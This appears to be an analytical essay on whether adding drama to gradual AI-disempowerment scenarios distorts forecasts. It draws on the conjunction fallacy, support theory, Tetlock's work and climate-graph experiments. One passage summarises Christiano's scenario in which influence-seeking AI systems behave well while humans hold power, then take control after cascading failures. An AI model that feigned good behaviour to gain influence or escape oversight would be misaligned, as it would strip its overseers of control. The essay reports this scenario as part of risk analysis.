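# Dramatizing gradual AI risk scenarios: urgency against forecast accuracy

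## Slow-erosion AI scenarios and why they rarely feel urgent

An AI risk scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might do serious and lasting harm. In the most familiar kind, a very capable system escapes human control and takes over quickly. In a slow-erosion scenario, which researchers have also described, AI causes lasting harm through many small steps, none of them decisive. No machine rebels and nothing remarkable happens on any given day, but people still end up with little say over their own future.

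Readers can find a slow-erosion story plausible, even likely, and do nothing about it. Believing that a harm is probable is different from wanting to put it ahead of other problems, and researchers measure the two separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, covered perceived risk, confidence and the priority that people would give to reducing the risk. A slow-erosion story can raise perceived risk without changing that priority.

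The obvious way to make a slow scenario feel urgent is to add drama, such as a day on which everything changed, a villain, or someone whose suffering the reader can follow. Any of these may make readers care more, but each also adds something to the forecast that the writer may not believe.

### Three accounts of slow erosion

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote an early and much-cited account of slow erosion, *What failure looks like* (2019). It has two parts, and only Part I describes a slow failure.

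Part I starts from the fact that some goals are much harder to measure than others. A campaign can easily check whether it persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether it helped him work out whether he should. Trial and error works when someone can score the results, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so AI will make institutions much better at whatever they can score. But the scores only approximate what people want. In this scenario, police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the people who complain. Investors own more and more on paper, while advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has some effect on the world.

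For a while people notice these gaps and patch the measures. Then the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that over to trial and error as well. The states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because for a time people do get richer. In the end humans have no real influence over where their society is going, and Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which a consensus recognises the failure.

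Part II is more sudden. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that wants influence for its own sake will score well too, because behaving well helps it gain influence while humans are still in charge. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and at that point good behaviour no longer helps these systems gain influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then starts a cascade of failures, and the systems that sought influence end up with it. Christiano calls Part I "going out with a whimper" and Part II "going out with a bang", but the two aren't fully separate, since he allows for bloodless versions of Part II in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

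The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also combines a slow build-up with a sudden end, but as stages of one process. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public argument almost impossible, and mass surveillance has taught people to censor themselves.

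Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout is the most visible event in the story, but on Kasirzadeh's account it is fatal because of the earlier erosion. Once the connected systems are fragile enough, even a modest shock can bring them down.

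*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, with no need for a final shock. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because none of them has ever been able to run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has taken around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so the people who do the work are also the customers whom producers must please.

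If the economy no longer needs human labour, wages stop flowing to households, households buy less, and firms have less reason to make what households want. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the oil-funded "rentier" state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't live on their taxes. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Redistributing AI wealth, for example, protects incomes but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their labour or taxes.

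None of this requires a breakthrough or a plot. Firms, officials and ordinary users follow their local incentives, and anyone who holds out loses ground to those who don't. In the milder version the economy booms and public services improve while human influence drains away. In the severe version people can no longer afford land, energy or food. Either way the authors expect the loss to be effectively irreversible, because people would have lost the means of correcting it. (They do assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises in both their account and Kasirzadeh's.)

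### No date, no culprit, nobody in particular harmed

Accounts of slow-erosion AI scenarios are detailed as arguments but thin as stories, because it is hard to say when the disaster happened, who caused it or whom it hurt.

Part I of Christiano's account answers none of these questions. Its actors are corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislation, and the only named people, Bob and Alice, are there to explain a point about persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues give no date either, and they say the process needs no deliberate action by AI systems. Their victim is humanity in general, which they compare at one point to cattle on an industrial farm. Kasirzadeh does better on the first question because she supplies a year and a trigger, but she never says who launched the cyberattack or names anyone among the billions left without electricity. By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario from 2025,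 describes a fast takeover through dated entries.

Academic habit only partly explains this. Kulveit and colleagues also presented their argument at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), with a summary for lay readers. The actors in that summary are still companies, states and "decision-makers at all levels". One of the paper's main claims is that nobody needs to intend the outcome, so a version with a conspirator would describe a different risk.

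Few people have tried to turn slow-erosion scenarios into fiction. L Rudolf L, who finds that concrete stories about transformative AI "feel very lacking", tried in the short story "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023). The title adapts Nick Bostrom's phrase for a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised consciousness away. In a comment on the story, L Rudolf L parodied a faithful telling as "many actors continued to be compelled by local incentives towards collective loss of control", followed by "zzzzz". L Rudolf L added that slow catastrophes make up a large part of many people's estimates of AI doom, "despite being less cinematic", and that the few concrete fictional treatments on the forum LessWrong were mostly about fast takeovers. The story tries to solve this problem with the image of a technological wonderland that disfigures itself as it rises over a dead world, though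 L Rudolf L called it "unclear" whether this worked. The mismatch between those estimates and the fiction is one writer's impression of one online community, but it is real enough to worry about. If stories mostly depict takeovers while slow erosion is left to essays, readers will find takeovers easier to imagine, regardless of which is more likely.

Readers can misunderstand these stories as well as be bored by them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues because he had been making a similar case "with little success". In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he then complained that the economist Tyler Cowen had misread it. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen assumed that the threat must come from AI systems coordinating with one another, when the paper describes a world in which they don't. This is a secondhand account of one reader's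 mistake, but it suggests that some readers will imagine a culprit when the story doesn't have one.

Mowshowitz also notes that "gradual" means gradual compared with a sudden takeover. The whole process might take five to ten years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. So a slow-erosion scenario can be near in time and still feel remote. This is a matter of psychological distance, meaning how remote a risk feels in time, place, likelihood or relevance to oneself. A story about "societal systems" can seem to have little to do with a reader's own life, even if the reader expects it to begin next year.

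### Slow violence

Environmental writers met the same difficulty decades earlier. *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), by the literary scholar Rob Nixon, uses the term "slow violence" for harm that "occurs gradually and out of sight", spread so widely over time and space that people don't usually think of it as violence. His examples include toxic drift, deforestation, acidifying oceans and the radioactive aftermath of wars. Slow disasters, he writes, are anonymous and "star nobody", so they don't hold an audience the way an avalanche or a burning tower does.

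Nixon argues that laws to prevent slow harm rarely show results within an election cycle, so politicians pass them when money is plentiful and drop them when it isn't. Voters and politicians alike come to treat environmental action as "critical yet not urgent", which also fits the reader who believes a slow-erosion story and moves on. Nixon wants images and stories dramatic enough to rouse the public. His model is Rachel Carson, who called her subject "death by indirection" and whose *Silent Spring* (1962) made a broad international public aware of the harm the pesticide DDT was doing.

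Writers on AI can follow Nixon's advice only up to a point, because slow-erosion scenarios are nearly all forecast. By the end of 1958 the United States had carried out sixty-seven nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and well into the 1980s women there were giving birth to infants who lived for a few hours. A story about one of those mothers makes a known harm easier to see. But to write about a ruined bookkeeper in 2040, a writer has to invent both her and the events that ruined her. Each of those events is a small prediction, so the forecast can become less accurate as it becomes more vivid. The difference is one of degree, since Nixon also writes about climate change, much of which lies ahead.

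In a newspaper essay reprinted on his blog, *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) argued that people respond to threats that have four features, and that global warming has none of them. It has no intending agent behind it ("global warming lacks a mustache"), doesn't offend anyone's moral sense, seems to threaten people's future rather than their present, and changes too slowly for them to notice. Gilbert was writing an opinion piece and reported no experiment, so the list should be read as a set of hypotheses. It also fits gradual disempowerment well, since few people are outraged when an office adopts a cheaper and more accurate service.

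### The terms, and a story to work with

Below, a dramatic device means any of three additions to a slow-erosion scenario. A turning point is a single datable event after which the story's outcome is settled or plainly visible. A named antagonist is an identified person, company or AI system whose intentions drive the harm. A vivid victim is an individual whose losses the reader follows closely. The turning point and the antagonist correspond to the sudden change and the agent with intentions on Gilbert's list, which does not include a victim.

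All three might work partly through narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. Absorbed readers tend to argue back less. This is good for a novelist but only partly good for a forecaster, because those readers may also stop asking how likely the scenario is.

It helps to have a plain example to which each device can be added. Here is a slow-erosion scenario in four sentences, invented for the purpose:

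> Over fifteen years, the local councils of a mid-sized country hand their planning, benefits and budget decisions to AI systems, one office at a time, because the systems cost less and make fewer mistakes. Officials can still overrule the systems, but they do so less each year, and the people who remember the old procedures retire. Residents still vote and file complaints, and the software answers every complaint politely but changes very little in response. By the end, election results no longer affect how the councils spend their money, and too few people know how to run a council to take the work back.

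Suppose the writer of this story puts the chance of some such outcome, in a country of this kind and over this period, at 10%. Both the number and the story are invented. The estimate covers the whole scenario class, meaning every way the general outcome could come about, and the four sentences describe only one of them. Christiano makes this distinction when he says that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", though he thinks the general danger is serious.

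Forecast fidelity is how closely the probabilities and warning signs a reader takes from a story match those its writer believes. For example, the writer may think the best early warning sign would be officials overruling AI systems less often. A story can convey the probabilities accurately but not the warning signs, or the reverse.

Implied probability is how likely a reader thinks the outcome is after reading, whether or not the text includes a number. If readers finish the council story thinking the outcome has an even chance, the story has misled them by a factor of five, even if every sentence in it is plausible.

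A warning sign is an observable change that should raise or lower belief that a scenario is under way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Intuitive signs can be misleading. In their simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only later, so a reader watching for falling pay would be wrongly reassured in those early stages.

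A reader who finishes the council story with an estimate of around 10%, and who would want to see the figures on overruled decisions, has understood the writer's forecast correctly but may feel no concern.

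## How added events and details change a scenario's probability

Suppose the writer of the council story adds a crisis to make the unconcerned reader care more. One morning in 2038, benefit payments stop across the country, and no official knows how to restart them. The cause is a fault in software from the country's largest supplier, whose managers hid it to keep their contracts. The new version has a date, a culprit and an event that would lead the news, but it is far less likely to come true than the original.

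### Multiplying down the story

The chance that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the chance of B if A happens. Since that chance can't be more than 1, the product can't be more than P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and it means that adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable.

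The writer's 10% estimate for erosion that people cannot reverse can be broken down in the same way. If the writer gives slow erosion of any kind a 20% chance and thinks half of those cases would be permanent, the result is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. The dramatized version starts from the same 20% and adds other events and details. All the numbers are invented.

| What the story claims | Chance, given everything above it | Chance of the story so far |
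|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion of the councils | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A public crisis | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| This supplier is the culprit | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| The crisis comes in 2038 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

The full story has a probability of 0.003, or about one in 330. Each addition is plausible, and 0.25 is generous for a single year, but there are several additions, and each removes most of the remaining probability.

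The middle column must contain conditional probabilities, because a crisis of this kind is more likely in a country whose officials have forgotten how to run the benefits office. The 0.3 is therefore the chance of a crisis given erosion. Multiplying the chance of erosion by the chance of such a crisis in countries generally would underestimate the chance of both happening.

The table also gives a 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14 chance of erosion without any public crisis. So the writer thinks that if the councils lose control, it will probably happen without such a crisis.

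### The exact story, its class and the reader's estimate

People who argue about a scenario are often talking about different probabilities. If a critic calls the story of the 2038 crisis wildly improbable and the writer answers that the danger is serious, both are right. The critic means the probability of the exact story (0.003), while the writer means the probability of the scenario class (0.20).

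Any story with enough detail has a tiny probability of happening exactly as written, even if it turns out to be true. If someone in 2010 had correctly predicted the events of 2020 month by month, a sensible forecaster would still have given that account almost no chance. So a low probability for the exact story doesn't mean the forecast is bad, and it won't mislead anyone who understands what it refers to.

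People act on the probability of the whole class of scenarios. A government deciding whether to keep some officials trained in the old procedures needs to know how likely erosion is in any form. If the writer says 20% and the evidence supports 2%, the writer misleads everyone who trusts that estimate, however carefully the story is told.

Even when the writer's estimate is right, the reader may infer a probability that is too low or too high. A reader who multiplies the probabilities, gets 0.003 and dismisses the whole danger has underestimated it by a factor of nearly seventy. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarassment*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related criticism of some well-known forecasts, arguing that breaking one failure story down into a conjunction of claims can miss other important dangers.

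A reader can also give a class of scenarios the right probability but misjudge what those scenarios look like. For example, someone might put erosion at 20%, as the writer does, but feel sure that it would come with a public crisis. That reader will wait for a crisis that never comes in most of the cases the writer has in mind.

Under the conjunction rule, a class of stories can't be less likely than any one story in it. A reader who gives the 2038 story a 25% chance must, to be consistent, give erosion in general at least 25%, which is already above the writer's figure. If vivid details do make stories seem more likely, they could inflate a whole forecast in this way.

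### When a longer story seems more likely

People often judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested for it in dozens of problems in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The best known concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who worries about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the longer description, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

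Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts of political events, which are more like AI scenarios than a personality sketch is. Their subjects were 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean, an average that a few very high answers don't dominate, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

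The longer story therefore got more than three times the probability of its ending. The inconsistency is even larger, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. If an invasion had accounted for half of the probability of a breakdown, a forecaster who believed the 0.14% should have given the longer story 0.07%.

Other items produced smaller gaps. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but they gave the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance. In a sample of 245 students, those who read about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people gave it a 2.2% chance, while those who read about a California earthquake causing such a flood gave that a 3.1% chance.

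An unrelated extra event has much less effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58% of them. When the age condition applied to a different man, picked separately, the figure fell to 29%. They argue that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is when they assume its cause, and that this higher probability pulls up their estimate for the two together. A reader of the council story might likewise judge it very likely that councils have lost control *if* nobody can restart the payments, and carry some of that confidence over to the whole story.

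Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another problem, students ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling. Among students who read that he had killed an employee, 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. Among those who read that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only make the claim less probable. Saying that the supplier hides a fault to keep its contracts adds a motive in the same way.

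Tversky and Kahneman also thought that scenarios make a result seem more probable if it comes from a sequence of likely steps, such as a successful plan, than if it can come about in many unlikely ways, even when the two results are equally probable. An AI takeover is usually a successful plan, while slow erosion can happen in many ways, few of them likely on their own. So even without a villain or a crisis, storytelling may make takeovers seem more probable relative to erosion than they are.

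### How far the fallacy reaches

Small changes to the question can prevent most of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error. When they also had students estimate the number of men over 55 before estimating the combination, the rate fell to 11%.

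Training in statistics helped in one version of the Linda problem, where 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates without that training. Betting also helped a little, with an error rate of 56% when students chose which statement about Linda to bet on. Tversky and Kahneman said they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make them in ordinary life.

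But most of these improvements come from tests in which people could compare the short version with the long one, while readers of a published scenario see only the long one. The Istanbul forecasters couldn't compare the versions either, and they made the error despite their experience. Training in statistics also made no difference when Tversky and Kahneman gave the short and long descriptions of Linda to different people.

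It is fair to object to calling the Istanbul result a fallacy, because nobody there saw both questions, so no single forecaster contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a route to a breakdown that the other group hadn't considered. In that case, the 0.14% was the mistake and the extra detail helped to correct it. The data are consistent with this reading, since they show that the two groups could not both be right but not which was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman themselves described the general tendency as overestimating events that fit a good story "and/or" underestimating events that don't.

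People might underestimate the probability of slow erosion because it gives them nothing to picture. A reader who goes from 5% to 15% after reading the dramatized council story has moved closer to the writer's estimate of 20%, even if the crisis in the story caused the whole increase. So a rise in readers' estimates isn't enough to show that a dramatic device misled them; the new estimates have to be compared with what the writer believes.

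### Imagining an outcome

A story may raise a probability estimate without supplying causes or motives. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it becomes easier to imagine.

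The effect was inconsistent, though. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change their predictions of how many games the team would win. An election between two well-known candidates is also much easier to picture than the decline of a council.

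Imagining an event can change what people do as well as what they expect. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, came to think these things more likely to happen to them. The researchers also told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and had others imagine enjoying them, before both groups were offered a subscription. Nearly half of those who had imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of those who had only heard about them. This is encouraging for a writer who wants readers to act as well as believe, but subscribing to cable is cheap and pleasant, and it isn't much like voting for a politician who promises to keep the old benefits office open.

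Whether imagining an event raises people's estimate of its probability may also depend on how easy it is to imagine. In the experiments in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 American election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve was hard, and people who struggled concluded that there can't have been many alternatives, unless they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. These were judgments about the past, so applying the results to forecasts is a stretch. If they do carry over, a reader who tries and fails to imagine how councils could lose control may take the failure as evidence that they won't. A written story spares the reader that effort, which can prevent this mistake but can also make the outcome seem more likely than it is.

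### Spelling out the possibilities

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a more general account of why detail raises estimates. Its main idea is that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. In the theory, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

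where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Unpacking a description, which means replacing a general term with a list of the things it covers, tends to increase its support, because the list includes possibilities that people would otherwise have overlooked. The theory also predicts that if people judge the parts of something separately, their estimates will usually add up to more than their estimate of the whole.

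In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the percentage of American married couples with exactly a given number of children. The number was the last digit of the student's telephone number, so nobody could have taken it as a hint. The average estimates for none, one, two and three children were each above 25% and added up to 145%, not counting couples with four or more.

A dramatized scenario typically unpacks only the disaster. It describes the stopped payments, the hidden fault and the officials who don't know what to do, but leaves the alternative as a single phrase such as "things turn out all right". A writer could unpack the alternative just as easily. A court might order councils to keep human staff, an auditor might notice that nobody overrules the systems any more, or voters in one city might insist on a change that other cities then copy. If support theory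 is right, leaving out these possibilities raises the reader's estimate of the disaster's probability, even when every sentence about the disaster is reasonable.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into untypical examples can instead lower its judged probability. Naming a bizarre culprit in a scenario could therefore make the whole danger seem less likely, which would also reduce forecast accuracy.

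### Experts whose probabilities came to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether constructing scenarios improves experts' political forecasts. Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that clients who imagine many futures will be less sure of any one. Tetlock had political experts imagine a range of outcomes for two questions, whether Canada would break up and how the Japanese economy would do. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them for Econlib (2006).

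Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because it led them to raise their estimates for things that then didn't happen.

The effect was strongest among open-minded experts working in their own specialism. Tetlock calls these people "foxes". They draw on many ideas, and in most of his research they forecast better than other experts. His "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory, dismissed the odder possibilities and were less affected. On this evidence, knowing a lot about AI and being willing to consider unfamiliar futures won't protect readers from the effect, and may make them more susceptible to it.

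Tetlock thinks this happens because, as the images become more vivid, it gets "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Experts who think hard about Quebec leaving Canada, and then about what Alberta would do next, have less attention for all the ways in which little changes. But his experts were constructing several scenarios at a time, which is more work than reading one. The Canadian and Japanese results can't show whether reading a single story would inflate estimates less, because it takes less effort, or inflate the estimate for one outcome more, because no other scenario competes with it.

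Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios, and *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them with explicit judgments of how likely each one is.

### The defence that a story is only one sample

A scenario writer can reasonably reply that the story is one sample from a class of scenarios, much as one patient's history can illustrate a disease, and not a prediction of its details. On this view, the details are useful because adding them forces the writer to settle questions that a general statement leaves open.

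The comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like* give good evidence for the second half of that answer. The researcher Carl Shulman complained there that Christiano's wording misled readers about how the story ends. He pointed to a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews described the first scenario as "human irrelevance" and not exactly extinction. Shulman thought the AI systems in such a world would end up controlling the armies, and that readers should know this.

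Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He had meant control of the military to be a central example of "influence", but conceded that the word doesn't suggest that. He also said that Part I was misleading in its focus on the period when people could still have done something. That period might look very short to an onlooker, and he expected a robot takeover soon afterwards. So a careful journalist had read a scenario with few concrete details and misunderstood how it ended.

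Shulman's request for more detail revealed a deeper disagreement. He asked whether an AI system trained to produce videos that people approve of would tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing near misses, in which AI developers had at least prevented the crudest kinds of cheating. Someone who expects things to go badly would describe cruder failures. The original post doesn't make Christiano's expectation obvious, and he explained it only after Shulman asked about the cameras.

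The claim that readers will treat the story as one sample is weaker. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent LessWrong commenter, doubted that any single story could capture most of the probability of an AI disaster. He listed five other scenarios, including AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane and AI-run companies that merge until one controls a country's whole economy. He worried that one vivid story would stick in readers' minds and convince them it was the main or only risk, "unless you really hammer the point that it's just one risk out of many".

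Christiano replied that two of the five, the merging companies and a sudden takeover, would change the details of his picture but not its broad outline. He classed the other three as different problems, since he had only been describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what they want. This is a good reply, but it also shows a flaw in the defence, because a story can only serve as a sample if the reader knows which class of scenarios it is drawn from. Wei Dai had a larger class in mind than Christiano did, because he had taken the post to be about AI risk in general. The post did contain a clarification, but Wei Dai missed it, partly because of a formatting bug. The discussion of remedies below covers whether a disclaimer can reliably tell readers which class is meant.

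Wei Dai offered no data, but an older experiment supports him. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have moved the probability of those causes into the "other" branch, but they moved only a small part of it. People who see one detailed AI scenario may likewise give too little weight to scenarios they haven't seen.

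This could lead to bad decisions as well as bad estimates. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sets out to examine several ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, partly because a measure that helps against one scenario can make another worse. According to the essay, this is especially true of the choice between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Readers of the dramatized council story might ask the state to take over the guilty supplier and run all the software itself. That would deal with the culprit, but it could make the slow erosion worse by leaving councils with even fewer ways to refuse the software.

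Christiano also wanted a plain, "business as usual" story so that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would aggravate it, such as a war or very sudden progress in AI. A reader who finds the 2038 crisis unbelievable may also reject the slow erosion, even though the writer thinks the erosion would probably happen without the crisis.

The word "sample" also suggests a fair draw, but writers choose stories that people will read. A comment under *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a forum post asking for short and concrete stories, calls this a "good-story bias". It recommends believing boring hypotheses somewhat more, and dramatic ones somewhat less, than the available stories would suggest. The comment doesn't give a figure for this adjustment, and no single figure could be right for every subject, but one for the council example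 can be worked out from the writer's own numbers. About seven in ten stories drawn fairly from the cases where erosion happens would contain no public crisis.

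## Adding a dramatic turning point

The dramatized council story adds a turning point when the benefit payments stop. We can isolate its effect by leaving out the dishonest supplier and supposing that the software simply fails in 2038, with the rest of the plain story unchanged.

In the plain version, officials might overrule the AI systems in 9% of cases one year, 8% the next and 6% a few years later (these figures are also invented). Readers can only pick the year the councils lost control more or less arbitrarily. In the new version, the moment is obvious, and readers see the earlier years as a build-up to it, so an experienced official's retirement in 2031 looks like a clue to what is coming.

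A turning point can decide a story's outcome or reveal one that earlier events had already decided. The payments crisis only reveals the outcome, because the councils had lost the ability to run the benefits office years before, when the people who knew the procedures retired. A reader who misses this will think that the councils were in control until 2038 and that there was still time to act in 2037.

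### The lake that stopped freezing

The closest experimental test of this effect used graphs about climate change. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told people about a fictional town with a lake where residents skated in winter. Some participants then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with matching correlations, so the trend over time was equally strong in both.

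They recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after attention checks. Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake record gave an average of 7.5, and those who saw the temperatures gave 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect size of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which is moderate for such a small change of format. Oddly, the people who saw only the lake record also gave higher ratings for how much the temperature had changed (7.3 against 6.6).

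The main result held in a replication with 440 people. It also held in a test with 301 people in which the temperature graph included a trend line, so the difference wasn't just due to people failing to notice that the temperatures were rising.

Liu and colleagues think yes/no records create an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment, they asked 398 people whether they could see a "changepoint", a point that departs markedly from the usual pattern. Of those who saw a lake record, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both graphs with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift. People who thought they saw a changepoint also rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.65 compared with 6.7 for everyone else.

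To explain the illusion, they built a statistical model that treats every year as a possible date for a sudden shift. For each year *i*, the model assumes that the lake froze with one fixed probability up to that year and with another fixed probability afterwards. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(shift at *i* given the data) ∝ P(data given a shift at *i*) × P(shift at *i*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the same for every year, so the years that fit the data best get the highest probabilities. For temperatures, the model assumes one average before the shift and another after it, with the same amount of random variation throughout.

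The model's probabilities were concentrated on fewer years with lake records than with temperatures. Winter temperatures vary a lot, so the model can attribute a slow rise to ordinary variation. It can do this less easily with a yes/no record. When Liu and colleagues made the model assume much less variation in temperature than there was, its probabilities also became concentrated on particular years in the temperature graphs.

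This model is optimal only for data that contain exactly one sudden shift. It always places a shift somewhere, even if the change was gradual. A reader of the dramatized council story is in a similar position, because the story gives a date for the change and leaves out the possibility that there was no single date.

The illusion probably explains only part of the effect. Among people who reported a changepoint, those who saw the lake record still gave higher ratings than those who saw the temperatures (7.95 against 7.21). The same was true among people who didn't report one or weren't sure (6.95 against 6.53). These averages suggest that if the lake and temperature groups had reported changepoints equally often, the gap between their ratings would have shrunk by about a fifth at most. But a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how sudden a change looks, so the illusion may matter more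 than this suggests.

Skating may also mean more to people than degrees do. Liu and colleagues tested this with another 200 people by labelling the same yes/no graph either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The more emotional labels made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

The main limitation for a scenario writer is that participants rated how serious a change was after a task of about two minutes. The experiments didn't measure whether participants later did anything about climate change, and they used past events, so participants didn't have to judge how likely the events were.

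### True records and invented events

Rachit Dubey, who co-wrote the study, told the environmental news site Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both graphs show the same amount of warming, and every point on a real lake's record shows something that happened. In a third experiment, with 247 people and records from five real lakes, the average ratings were 7.76 for the freeze records and 6.71 for the temperatures.

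A yes/no record leaves out the temperatures and shows only which side of a threshold each winter fell on, so the choice of threshold has some influence over what readers see. The choice of lakes matters more. Liu and colleagues used the five with the strongest trends, which is reasonable in an experiment about perception, but a campaigner who did the same would exaggerate how quickly lakes in general are losing their ice. Even though the lake records were accurate, most people who saw them believed there had been a sudden shift that wasn't in the data.

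Such a display shows only part of what is known, however, and a suspicious reader can ask for the rest. The council story could include a similar display by stating, for each year, whether officials in a given office had overruled the software even once. The answer might be yes every year for a decade, then yes in some years and no in others, then no every year. This adds no new prediction to the forecast, because the answers follow from the decline the writer already expects.

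The payments crisis is different because it adds an event that the writer expects in only 30% of the cases where erosion happens, and readers have no record of it to check. The lake experiments give some reason to think that a before and an after will make the story feel more serious. But Dubey's defence works because the lake really did stop freezing, so it doesn't cover a crisis the writer made up.

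### The dispute over climate tipping points

Climate scientists have their own version of the turning point, the tipping point, which the UN's climate panel (the IPCC) defines as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientists adopted the term partly to convey urgency. James Hansen, who helped popularise the term, told a state regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point.

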